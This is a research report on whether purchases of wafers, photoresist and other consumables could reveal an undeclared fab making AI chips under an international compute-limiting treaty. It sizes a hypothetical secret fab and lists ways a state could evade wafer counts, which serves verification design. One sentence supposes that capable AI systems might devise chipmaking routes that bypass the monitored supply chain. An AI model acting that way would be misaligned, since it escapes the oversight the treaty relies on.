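# Materials, consumables and equipment as evidence of undeclared chip production

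## What an undeclared fab is and why its purchases might reveal it

A fab, short for semiconductor fabrication plant, is a factory that builds electronic circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. The processors that companies use to train and run large AI models come from a small number of these plants. No agreement yet obliges states to limit or report their production of such chips. Several research groups have drafted one, and any such draft has to account for a state that signs, declares its publicly known fabs, and secretly builds another. An undeclared fab is one that a state has a duty to report but keeps hidden. The verifier is whoever checks compliance, whether an international inspectorate or another government.

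A verifier might look for an undeclared fab by using satellites to find the building, or by finding people who have worked in it. Purchases offer separate evidence, because a working fab needs wafers, light-sensitive chemicals, gases and replacement parts for as long as it runs, and the firms that sell these things keep records of their customers. How much a verifier could learn from those records depends on what chipmaking requires and who else buys the same things.

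### From wafer to chip

A fab builds a chip as a stack of patterned films, one layer at a time. Suppose the next layer needs narrow trenches in an insulating film. A deposition tool first lays down the film: gases flow into a chamber, react on the wafer's surface and leave a solid coating, often only nanometres thick. A coating machine then spins the wafer to spread photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, evenly across it. Next, a scanner does the lithography, or printing with light. It illuminates a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern at about four times its final size, and its optics shrink the image onto the resist. The light alters the resist so that a developer liquid can wash away the exposed areas and leave a stencil. An etching tool then removes the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare, usually with a plasma of fluorine or chlorine compounds. Acids, solvents and ultrapure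 water strip off the remaining resist, and the clean wafer goes back for its next film.

Between rounds, other machines implant atoms that change the silicon's electrical behaviour, heat the wafer or polish it flat. An advanced chip takes dozens of rounds and roughly three months. Workers then test the wafer and cut it into dies, the small rectangles that each hold one circuit. An AI chip also needs packaging, which joins a large logic die (the part that calculates) to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Other specialised plants make this fast memory.

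Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography scanners use laser light at 248 or 193 nanometres, and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light at 13.5 nanometres, which prints much finer detail in one exposure. A DUV scanner can approach the same fineness if the operator splits one layer's pattern over several masks and exposures, but this takes more time and resist and spoils more wafers. Each grade of photoresist suits one wavelength, so an order for resist is also evidence of the kind of scanner it will be used in.

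| Step | What the fab uses up and must keep buying | What it buys once and keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blank silicon wafers | |
| Deposition | Process gases, liquid chemicals, metal targets, chamber parts | Deposition tools |
| Resist coating and development | Photoresist, solvents, developer | Coating and developing machines |
| Exposure | Neon-based laser gas (DUV) or tin (EUV) | Scanners |
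| Etching | Fluorine and chlorine gases, chamber parts | Etching tools |
| Cleaning | Acids, hydrogen peroxide, solvents, ultrapure water | Cleaning machines |
| Polishing | Abrasive slurry, polishing pads | Polishing machines |

The materials and parts in the middle column are consumables. Masks fit neither column well, since the operator needs a new set for each chip design but can use that set on thousands of wafers. A state buys a scanner once, and may have done so years before it signed any agreement. A fab buys consumables repeatedly, in quantities that rise and fall with the number of wafers entering production, so in principle these purchases can show a verifier that a fab is running and roughly how many wafers it is processing.

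Not everything a fab needs leaves such a trail. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists design software, equipment and materials, explicit knowledge such as intellectual property, and the know-how of skilled staff. Equipment and materials travel as freight, with a seller, a weight and a delivery address, but software and stolen designs can cross a border on a memory stick.

### Why an agreement on AI would reach back to the fab

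Proposals to limit AI development mostly work through hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. The most detailed treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia processor used in the field as a unit of computing power. The paper estimates that sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level. Scaling that estimate, 10,000 hidden chips would need a little over a day, ignoring the difficulty of linking so many together.

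Ten thousand chips is not a large number by the standards of illicit trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, in breach of US export controls, with a median of 660,000. Hidden chips are also hard to find. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, similar to some 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably conceal it. They recommend tracking chips from the place of manufacture and relying less on spotting data centres.

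Under such a regime, inspectors would count chips as they leave declared fabs and follow each one to its destination. That makes smuggling harder, but it also makes a secret fab more attractive, because inspectors cannot count the chips leaving a plant they don't know about. Scher and Thiergart write that many verification approaches require secret production of AI chips to be infeasible, but they leave how to make it so to other work. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips are useful for a few years, whereas the capacity to make them lasts much longer, so a state could join the agreement, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. Their draft is therefore stricter about transfers of chip-making equipment than about transfers of chips.

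### What the published proposals say about inputs

The clearest call to watch a fab's suppliers is in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which considers how a state might make AI chips in secret. The state could under-report the output of a declared fab or hide extra machines inside one. In both cases, Baker would have monitors check the plant's procurement for undeclared purchases. A state could also, "theoretically", use an undeclared fab. Such a fab has no known purchasing office to audit, so monitors would instead check fab suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of materials or machines. Verifiers would also use satellites and other national intelligence to look for construction, and would resolve suspicions through challenge inspections, which are visits to a particular site at a verifier's demand.

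Baker tentatively judges the whole scheme highly reliable because it has many overlapping checks and similar methods have a good record in nuclear arms control. For chips that might reach undeclared locations, Baker thinks one combination of checks could detect an attempted violation with a probability of at least 90 percent. It combines instruments on chip-making machines, the various methods for finding undeclared machines, spot checks for missing chips and a waiting period before anyone destroys old chips. None of these checks is specific to an undeclared fab. The nuclear record that Baker reviews is also least reassuring about finding undeclared sites, because an early inspection system designed around declared sites repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones.

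There is some evidence that sellers' records can be assembled. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, used toolmakers' sales data to chart what Chinese firms had bought. The data were detailed enough to separate sales to state-owned enterprises and to companies under US restrictions from other sales. However, these customers were mostly buying lawfully and under their own names. Sales records also identify who paid for a machine, but not necessarily where it is now.

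The sixth article of the MIRI draft treaty has a technical body monitor both fabs and the "key inputs to chip production", to prevent an unmonitored supply chain from developing alongside the declared one. As a starting point, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring HBM production, logic die fabrication, later steps such as packaging and testing, and EUV machines. Very few companies supply each of these. The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine, and two or three firms dominate HBM. From this they infer that the supply chain would be fairly easy to monitor and "hard to clandestinely replicate", though they note that China has an emerging chain of its own. Their starting list omits photoresist, gases, wafers and spare parts, although the phrase "key inputs" could include them.

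Scher and Thiergart likewise emphasize EUV machines, and think tracking them would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production "for years". They expect that building state-of-the-art production would be very difficult without the hundreds to thousands of experts in the field, so they propose tracking those people too. They add that very capable AI systems might one day devise new ways of making chips that bypass the monitored supply chain altogether.

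China's recent experience makes EUV machines look less decisive. Export controls have kept them out of the country, but American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest chipmaker, and its main customer Huawei acquiring and repurposing older DUV immersion scanners, which sharpen the image by placing water between lens and wafer. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, most of the immersion scanners ASML delivered in 2024 went to China. The resulting output is small compared with what the US-led industry makes. McGuire (2025) argued in congressional testimony that a country needs the most advanced equipment to make the most advanced chips, which may well be right. But a state planning a secret training run could accept inferior chips if it had enough of them, and a verifier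 who watched only EUV machines would miss the fab that made those chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because the fabs would have to be too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to remain true in the coming years, but give no figures for the size or complexity required. They worry that better algorithms will lower the compute threshold, the amount of computing power at which a violation becomes possible, until a small covert fab can make enough chips. Even then, they argue, verification would fail first because of hidden data centres, since a fab is larger and easier to detect than a data centre that holds the same forbidden capacity. They think that tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips would help.

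The same paper compares eight proposals and sorts their measures against uncontrolled acquisition of chips into eleven categories. Fab inspections, production tracking and export controls on fab equipment each have a row, but materials and consumables do not. A 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues is one of the eight, and the comparison lists it as including fab inspections and production tracking. The categories are broad, and the MIRI draft's "key inputs" are not listed separately, so the missing row does not prove that nobody mentioned materials, but it suggests that the subject has been given little weight.

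AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Factories that make AI chips would have to register, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains, and both governments would take part in auditing them. *AI 2040* estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Investigators would find most of them in giant data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia. The estimate covers only chips already made and sold, not those a secret fab might add later.

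All these writers assume or assert that monitoring production and its inputs would work, but none reports a test. A test might remove a known fab's name from its purchase records and see whether an analyst could distinguish it from other buyers. The judgements that a covert supply chain is out of reach also do not independently confirm one another, because Aaron Scher is the first author of both MIRI papers, and Koopmanschap and Barten take the control regime they assess largely from the later one.

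### Two conditions for a useful signature

A signature is an observable pattern that is more likely if an undeclared fab exists than if it does not. Purchases of an input make a good signature only if the fab cannot operate without that input and few lawful buyers want it. Lawful buyers include declared fabs, makers of display screens and solar panels, and anyone else with a permitted use.

A pattern of purchases is stronger evidence of an undeclared fab the more likely a fab is to produce it and the less likely ordinary commerce is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a fab exists, given the pattern, equal the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the chance of seeing the pattern if the fab exists divided by the chance of seeing it if there is none. In an invented example, a verifier starts with a 1 percent suspicion, and an undeclared fab would produce the pattern 90 percent of the time.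 If ordinary commerce produces the same pattern 30 percent of the time, the ratio is 3 and the suspicion rises only to about 3 percent. If ordinary commerce produces it 2 percent of the time, the ratio is 45 and the suspicion rises to about 31 percent, which might justify a closer look at a particular customer or site.

How much a fab needs the input determines the top of the ratio, and also how much a verifier learns from finding nothing. With the second set of numbers, a verifier who looks and finds nothing can lower the estimated probability of an undeclared fab from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. If the fab could easily switch to something else or use a stockpile, finding nothing would prove very little.

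Most inputs are either indispensable to a fab or bought by few others, but not both. Every fab needs sulphuric acid, but the fertiliser industry also buys it in bulk. Silicon wafers are just as necessary, but every chipmaker orders them. EUV scanners have very few buyers, but a fab that relies on DUV can do without them. Few companies make HBM, and today's leading AI chips depend on it, but it is added after the logic die is finished, so a purchase points to a packaging line and only indirectly to the fab behind it. EUV photoresist comes closer to meeting both conditions, since a fab with EUV scanners needs it to print with them and only a few companies run such scanners. A fab that prints its finest layers with DUV would order 193-nanometre resist instead, and the verifier would have to pick it out from the many ordinary chipmakers that do the same.

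## Sizing the fab: wafers, layers and exposures

How easily a verifier could pick out those resist orders depends partly on their size, and so on how many wafers the fab processes. Nobody has published a plan for a secret AI chip fab, so this section uses a hypothetical one. This undeclared reference fab makes one million good, large AI dies a year on 300 mm wafers, the standard size for advanced chips, using a 7 nm-class process. The label "7 nm" names a generation of chipmaking, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. The American Enterprise Institute gives Huawei's 2026 target as 1.6 million logic dies, so the reference fab would add more than half again to that total.

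### From dies to wafers

Suppose each die covers 800 square millimetres. That is close to the limit, because a single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850. A standard approximation gives the number that fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer = π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second estimates how many dies the round edge cuts through by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. With d at 300 and A at 800, the formula gives 88.4 minus 23.6, or 64 whole dies. It ignores the saw gaps between dies and the unusable rim of the wafer, so a real wafer might hold slightly fewer.

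Many of the 64 dies on a wafer will not work, and the share that do is called the yield. At an assumed yield of 40 percent, a wafer gives 25.6 good dies on average. Making one million good dies a year then takes about 39,000 wafers, or about 3,250 wafer starts (blank wafers entering production) a month.

The 40 percent yield has some support. In *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, Tsai and Li relay a Financial Times report from early 2025 that yield on Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator had reached nearly 40 percent on SMIC's 7 nm process, and that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent. But Morgan Stanley expected 30 percent by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which relies on a snippet of the bank's report that a social media user posted. Wccftech separately reported that Mizuho also put SMIC's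 yield at about 30 percent. At 30 percent, the reference fab would need 4,340 wafer starts a month.

These yields are for a smaller die, however. Each of the two logic dies in a 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area and A is the die area. A yield of 40 percent at 665 square millimetres would then fall to about 33 percent at 800, and a yield of 30 percent to about 24. Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If that chip yields 70 percent, as Epoch AI assumes, an 800-square-millimetre die would yield about 12 percent.

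| Yield at 800 mm² | Basis | Wafers a year | Wafer starts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Huawei's reported target, taken at face value | 26,000 | 2,170 |
| 40% | Reported 910C yield, taken at face value | 39,000 | 3,250 |
| 33% | The same yield, adjusted for die size | 47,000 | 3,900 |
| 24% | The banks' 30%, adjusted for die size | 66,000 | 5,500 |
| 12% | Epoch AI's phone-chip calculation | 130,000 | 10,900 |

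A reasonable range for recent Chinese production is therefore 3,250 to 5,500 wafer starts a month. The reference fab stays at the lower figure, which makes it harder to detect. Actual production may have needed fewer wafer starts, because "yield" in press reports may refer to finished accelerators, after packaging losses. The yield of the bare dies would then have been above 40 percent.

The formula can also be used to check published forecasts against each other. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend chips. At about 80 dies of the 910C's size per wafer and a 30 percent yield, that is some two million good dies a year. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected SMIC to make nearly 2.5 million dies that year, enough for one million 910Cs, with two dies each, and almost half a million single-die 910Bs.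 The two forecasts roughly agree.

A secret fab could perform much worse than SMIC, whose engineers have had years of practice. TrendForce, a market research firm, describes SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process, N+2, as still the most stable and highest-yielding of China's advanced processes. But STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that SMIC is licensing N+2 and its successor, N+3, to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction. If so, the government could presumably also order SMIC to share its process with a hidden plant, which might then start well above the bottom row of the table.

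### Monitor and test wafers

The fab also buys wafers that never become chips. Operators run monitor wafers through a tool to measure film thickness or count stray particles, and use others to fill empty furnace slots or try out new recipes. Assuming the reference fab buys one such wafer for every five product wafers it starts, its orders rise from 3,250 to 3,900 wafers a month.

That ratio could be far off. A fab that is still tuning its process might use as many test wafers as product wafers, which would double the order to 6,500, while a settled fab can strip, repolish and reuse its monitor wafers. A verifier who knows only how many blank wafers a fab bought can therefore estimate its output only roughly. Most test and monitor wafers go through only a few tools, so they add much more to wafer orders than to exposures.

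### From dies to finished accelerators

An accelerator usually contains more than one logic die. Nvidia's Blackwell, a current Western design, joins two dies of nearly the maximum size, so one million dies would make 500,000 packages in that layout. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of Huawei's earlier accelerators worked after packaging. At that rate, 400,000 of the packages would work. They would not match Blackwell's performance, because a 7 nm process cannot make circuits as dense as Nvidia's.

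Huawei's current Ascend 950 also has two logic dies, but each measures only about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller size to improve yield. The formula gives 143 dies of this size per wafer. A process that yields 40 percent at 800 square millimetres yields about 63 percent at 400, so each wafer gives 90 good dies instead of 25.6. The reference fab's 39,000 wafers would then produce 3.5 million good dies and, after packaging losses, about 1.4 million accelerators. That is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.5 million for Huawei's entire Ascend output in 2026.

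The annual outputs of the two designs are closer in computing power than in these counts. An Ascend 950 has roughly half the arithmetic performance of an H100, so 1.4 million of them equal about 700,000 H100s. If performance grows in proportion to silicon area, an accelerator with two 800-square-millimetre dies on the same process would match about one H100, and the fab would make 400,000 H100-equivalents a year. With either design, the fab needs less than ten days to make 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the MIRI draft's training limit in little more than a day.

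Memory supply might limit production. With eight stacks of HBM in each package, as in Blackwell, 400,000 accelerators would need 3.2 million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, to produce only about two million in 2026. But production would not necessarily leave a trail of HBM orders, since Epoch AI thinks one version of the Ascend 950 probably uses slower, more ordinary memory.

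### Exposures per wafer

An exposure is one pass of one wafer through a scanner, and it uses up resist. A modern 7 nm logic chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The brokerage Founder Securities estimated in July 2026 that a 7 nm process can have more than 35 layers printed with immersion scanners (金融界, *方正证券：光刻材料全链条国产提速 高端品进入规模化交付新阶段*, 2026).

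Assuming round minimums of 80 exposures per wafer, 35 of them immersion, the reference fab makes 260,000 exposures a month, including 114,000 immersion exposures. That is about 1.4 million immersion exposures a year, which a single modern scanner could in theory make, although a real fab would need several. The other 45 exposures on each wafer use older, lower-resolution lithography. Founder Securities counts 25 to 30 layers of 248-nanometre (KrF) exposure for processes between 65 and 16 nm. If a 7 nm process uses about as many, the fab would make 81,000 to 98,000 KrF exposures a month.

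According to the American Enterprise Institute, a fab without EUV must expose each of the dozen or so most critical layers two, three or even four times. If the count of 80 leaves out those repeats, the total is between 92 and 116 exposures per wafer.

Fine patterns do not always need repeated exposures, however. In self-aligned patterning, the fab prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two narrow lines for each one printed. Doing this twice gives four. When STEEL Team and colleagues cut open a Huawei phone processor that SMIC had made on N+3, they found the lowest layer of wiring spaced at 32.5 nanometres, which is consistent with quadrupling, and the next two layers at 38 and 40, consistent with doubling. They also infer that SMIC makes the fins, the upright ridges of silicon that form the transistors, by quadrupling a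 single printed pattern with lines 128 nanometres apart. The fab still needs further exposures to cut gaps in the lines, but it does some of the patterning with deposition and etching tools instead of scanners. Two fabs making equally dense chips could therefore buy noticeably different amounts of resist.

The estimate for a version of the fab with EUV assumes that twelve critical layers would otherwise take two immersion passes each. Replacing those 24 exposures with 12 EUV exposures leaves 68 per wafer: 12 EUV, 11 immersion and 45 coarser ones. At the same 3,250 wafer starts, that makes 221,000 exposures a month, including 39,000 with EUV. Assuming three passes per critical layer would account for 36 immersion exposures, one more than the minimum of 35 without EUV. That seems too many, because EUV fabs still use immersion scanners for less demanding layers.

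The split agrees with another American Enterprise Institute estimate, that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Here the ratio is 35 fine exposures to 23, or about 1.5. The agreement is weak evidence, since the estimate seems to rest on the same dozen critical layers. An EUV fab would probably also have a better yield and so need fewer wafers.

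### A tenth of the size, and ten times

Keeping yield and process fixed, everything scales in proportion.

| | Tenth-size fab | Reference fab | Tenfold fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 800 mm² dies a year | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Accelerators a year, two dies each | 40,000 | 400,000 | 4 million |
| Wafer starts a month | 325 | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| Wafers bought a month, with monitors | 390 | 3,900 | 39,000 |
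| DUV-only: exposures a month | 26,000 | 260,000 | 2.6 million |
| DUV-only: immersion exposures | 11,400 | 114,000 | 1.1 million |
| With EUV: exposures a month | 22,000 | 221,000 | 2.2 million |
| With EUV: EUV exposures | 3,900 | 39,000 | 390,000 |

In practice a small fab would do worse than the first column shows. It needs at least one of nearly every tool, each tool needs its own monitor wafers, and engineers who see fewer wafers have less data for finding the causes of defects. The tenth-size fab is still the most troubling case for a verifier, because it starts about eleven wafers a day but in a year could supply several times the 10,000 H100-equivalents that would matter under the MIRI draft.

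The middle column closely matches a plant that already exists. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Huali, the contract-manufacturing arm of Hua Hong, planned to process a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of the year, according to CNews' *Китайский гигант микроэлектроники запускает выпуск ИИ-чипов на новом техпроцессе* (2026). Development had started the year before at a known Shanghai fab, with help from Chinese toolmakers, and nobody had reported it publicly until then. Although the fab itself was never hidden, the case shows that a company can keep a 7 nm line out of the news for months, at least where it has no duty to declare one.

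### Against national and world capacity

Patel and colleagues estimated, in what they called a conservative forecast, that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. The reference fab's capacity would be about 5 percent of the 2026 figure. The tenfold fab's would be more than half, and a state would probably struggle to equip a fab that size without suppliers noticing.

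The reference fab's 3,250 wafer starts a month are less than half a percent of the combined total for SMIC and CXMT, and an even smaller share of all Chinese chipmaking, since China has many other fabs. SMIC shipped 2.9 million wafers in the second quarter of 2026 and ran at 93.7 percent of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. The company counts in 8-inch equivalents, and a 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so its capacity is equivalent to about 460,000 of the larger wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make another 257,000 a month in 2026.

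The same forecast implies a minimum for world DRAM production. If CXMT's 257,000 wafers are just under 15 percent of global output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, the world makes at least 1.7 million DRAM wafers a month. The reference fab's output is about 0.2 percent of that total, which excludes wafers for processors, flash memory and all other chips.

Ordinary growth could hide a fab of this size in the totals. SMIC's shipments rose 14 percent in that quarter, an increase of roughly 53,000 large-wafer equivalents a month, or the output of about sixteen reference fabs. Patel and colleagues forecast growth in its advanced capacity of more than four reference fabs in a year. To detect a gap of 3,250 wafers a month between national wafer consumption and the declared total, a verifier would need both figures to be accurate to a fraction of a percent. Comparing only the inputs specific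 to 7 nm production would need much less precision, because the fab makes up about 5 percent of SMIC's 7 nm capacity.

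## Silicon wafers: how far supply limits output

A fab can print chips without an EUV scanner by using older machines, but it cannot make them without wafers. China is largely self-sufficient in 200 mm wafers, according to CNews, but the reference fab could not use them because toolmakers design 7 nm-class equipment for 300 mm wafers. If a verifier could count every 300 mm wafer in a country, the number with no known use would set an upper limit on secret output.

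### From quartz to wafer

Making a wafer is largely a matter of purifying silicon. *Purer than pure* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. First, a smelter reduces quartz with carbon to silicon metal, which is 98 to 99 percent pure. A chemical plant then converts the metal into a gas and decomposes the gas in a Siemens reactor, which leaves polysilicon, a solid made of many small crystals with about one foreign atom in a billion. In the third stage, the Czochralski process, a machine melts the polysilicon in a crucible, dips a seed crystal into the melt and slowly draws it upwards while turning it. Silicon freezes onto the seed in the same atomic arrangement, forming one large crystal. Most impurities stay behind in the melt, leaving about one foreign atom in a hundred billion in the crystal.

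The wafer maker grinds this crystal into an exact cylinder, slices it with fine wires, grinds both faces of each slice flat, etches away the damaged surface and polishes the slice. Wafers for logic chips usually then go through epitaxy, in which a silicon-bearing gas in a hot chamber deposits a few micrometres of new crystal that continues the lattice underneath. The fab later builds its transistors in this layer. It has fewer flaws than the pulled crystal, which picks up oxygen from its crucible, and the wafer maker can set the layer's electrical properties separately.

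Tracking raw silicon is a poor way to find a hidden fab, because all the wafers that the reference fab buys in a year contain only about six tonnes of it. China made more than 90 percent of the world's polysilicon in 2023, according to Roussilhe and colleagues, and most polysilicon goes into solar panels. Supply is more limited at the single-crystal stage. Roussilhe and colleagues count about 35 factories in the world that can make single-crystal wafers, and fewer that can make them at 300 mm for advanced chips. National Silicon Industry Group (NSIG, 沪硅产业), one of China's largest wafer makers, says in its 2026 half-year report (*上海硅产业集团股份有限公司2026 年半年度报告*) that the main technical bottlenecks are growing near-perfect 300 mm crystals, polishing them extremely flat and measuring the result, and claims to have overcome all three.

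### Who makes them

Five firms have long dominated the wafer trade. The Korea Herald's *China’s silicon wafer rise adds pressure in AI chip race* lists them as Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. Roussilhe and colleagues attribute more than half of single-crystal wafer production to the two Japanese firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the top five's share at 90 percent and labels the figure a 2025 analyst estimate, but the surrounding text cites work from 2021.

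That 90 percent figure is probably out of date, at least by volume. The industry association SEMI (2026) reports that makers shipped 12,973 million square inches of silicon in 2025, equal in area to about 9.9 million 300 mm wafers a month. Xi'an Eswin Material Technology, China's largest producer, made and sold more than a million 300 mm wafers in June 2026, according to TechNews' *奕斯偉 12 吋矽晶圓單月破百萬片，穩居中國市場龍頭* (2026). At that rate, Eswin alone would supply about a tenth of the world's silicon by area, which would leave nothing for any other maker if the five firms still held 90 percent.

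David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein Research, gives a much higher estimate for China, putting its share of world wafer capacity at 3 percent in 2020 and about 28 percent in 2025, according to CafeF's *Trung Quốc tham vọng nội địa hóa 70% tấm bán dẫn*, which relays a Nikkei Asia report. Capacity overstates sales, because new plants take time to fill. It overstates revenue even more, because Chinese makers charge low prices. NSIG's 300 mm volume rose by more than 90 percent in the first half of 2026, but revenue from those wafers rose by less than 60 percent. The five firms probably still hold most of the market, and a larger share of the top end.

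The main Chinese makers are expanding quickly. The table draws on company figures in NSIG's report, The Korea Herald and TrendForce's *China’s 12-Inch Silicon Wafers Hit the Accelerator with Billions in New Capacity* (2026).

| Maker | 300 mm wafers a month, mid-2026 | Expansion | Products and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eswin | Over 1 million made and sold | 1.8 million once three plants reach full output | Supplies Micron, TSMC, GlobalFoundries and UMC; Samsung and SK hynix are testing its wafers |
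| NSIG | Capacity of 1 million | 1.2 million by the end of 2026 | Polished and epitaxial wafers for logic, memory, image sensors and power chips |
| Lion Microelectronics | 187,000 sold, on average | | Polished and epitaxial; 46 percent of units are epitaxial |
| CCMC | | Projects for 300,000 and 200,000 under construction | Polished and epitaxial |
| TCL Zhonghuan | | 700,000 at a planned Shenzhen plant | Polished, epitaxial, and dummy or test wafers |

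A shortage of wafers would not stop the Chinese state from building the reference fab. Eswin has said that 1.2 million wafers a month would meet about 40 percent of Chinese demand, which implies total demand of about three million a month. The reference fab would order 3,900 a month, including monitor wafers, or 0.13 percent of Chinese demand and 0.04 percent of world shipments. NSIG alone expects to add capacity for 200,000 wafers a month in the second half of 2026, enough to supply about fifty such fabs.

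### How the ceiling works

A verifier can calculate the most wafers that secret production could have used in a given period. The verifier adds domestic production and imports to the country's stock at the start of the period, then subtracts exports, the wafers that declared fabs used and the stock left at the end.

With 1,000 leftover wafers a month, an undeclared fab could make at most 64,000 of the reference fab's 800-square-millimetre dies a month if every die worked, and about 25,600 at a yield of 40 percent. Unlike an estimate from resist orders, this one does not require the verifier to guess how many layers the fab prints or which scanners it owns.

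The ceiling's tightness depends on how well the verifier can account for everyone else's wafers. If 1 percent of China's three million a month remained unexplained, the missing 30,000 wafers would be enough to supply nearly eight reference fabs. The tenfold fab needs 39,000 a month, so on these numbers a wafer count could rule out a secret operation of that size but not a single reference fab.

### Where wafers escape the count

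Domestic wafer makers are the largest gap in the evidence. In 2020, a verifier could have set a rough limit on Chinese output by asking a handful of foreign firms what they had sold there. Dai estimates that Chinese makers met about half of the country's 300 mm demand in 2025. That is about 1.5 million of three million wafers a month, enough for almost 400 reference fabs, and foreign sales records would miss all of these wafers. The gap is growing, and the government wants domestic makers to supply 70 percent by the end of 2026. CNews, also relaying Nikkei Asia, describes this as an unwritten requirement for chipmakers.

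An agreement would therefore have to count wafers from Eswin, NSIG and their rivals, and the verifier would still have to trust or check their books. Losses would not deter a government from paying for some extra, unrecorded production. *关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), the reply by NSIG (沪硅产业) to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, gives the company's gross margin as minus 9 percent in 2024 and minus 17 percent in 2025. A Shanghai state investment company has nevertheless agreed to put four billion yuan into NSIG's 300 mm business, partly by converting debt into shares. The exchange had asked for prices and costs by wafer size, use and manufacturing process, which is close to the breakdown a verifier would want. NSIG withheld part of its reply as commercially secret, so an agreement would need to give the verifier the right to see such records.

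The Korea Herald distinguishes prime wafers, which meet the tight specifications for commercial chips, from cheaper test wafers. One factory can make both, as TCL Zhonghuan intends to do in Shenzhen, so a dishonest maker could relabel production wafers as test wafers. Counting every 300 mm wafer regardless of grade would prevent this, but a declared fab could still exaggerate how many test wafers it uses. If a memory maker with CXMT's forecast volume of 257,000 wafers a month used 20 test wafers for every 100 product wafers but reported 21.5, it could divert about 3,900 wafers a month, the reference fab's whole order. Test wafer use varies far more than that among honest fabs, so an inspector would struggle to dispute the reported figure.

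Reclaimed wafers, which a fab has stripped and repolished after a test, allow something similar. Chipmakers normally keep them for further tests, since each round thins them and may leave contamination. But a state that cared more about secrecy than yield might add a fresh epitaxial layer and make chips on them. A wafer sold once would then serve as a test wafer in a declared fab and later as a product wafer in a hidden one. To close this route, inspectors would have to follow used wafers until someone destroyed them.

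Finally, a state could buy its wafers before the count began. The reference fab needs 46,800 a year, which Eswin makes in about a day and a half. TrendForce's figures for Lion Microelectronics imply prices of about 800 yuan for an epitaxial wafer and 330 yuan for a polished one. At those prices, a year's supply costs roughly 34 million yuan, or 5 million dollars. If the wafers stay usable in storage, neither the quantity nor the cost would stop a state from stockpiling several years' worth.

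### Whether grades separate the buyers

A verifier would need less precision if the reference fab's wafers differed from everyone else's. The clearest division is between epitaxial and plain polished wafers. SEMI attributes growing demand for advanced epitaxial wafers to logic, and for polished wafers to high-bandwidth memory. NSIG likewise lists its projects to develop new 300 mm epitaxial wafers under logic chips, and those for "defect-free" wafers, whose crystal itself has almost no voids, under memory. Separating the two types would let a verifier set aside much of what memory makers such as CXMT buy.

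Too many lawful buyers would remain, because ordinary logic chips and power devices also use epitaxial wafers, including switches that NSIG is developing for cars and industrial equipment. Lion Microelectronics sold about 86,000 epitaxial 300 mm wafers a month in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The reference fab's 3,250 product wafers would be less than 4 percent of the sales of this one mid-sized maker. A hidden fab could also order polished wafers and have the epitaxial layer grown elsewhere. CCMC already runs polishing and epitaxy at separate sites, so a polished wafer shipped to another plant need not look unusual.

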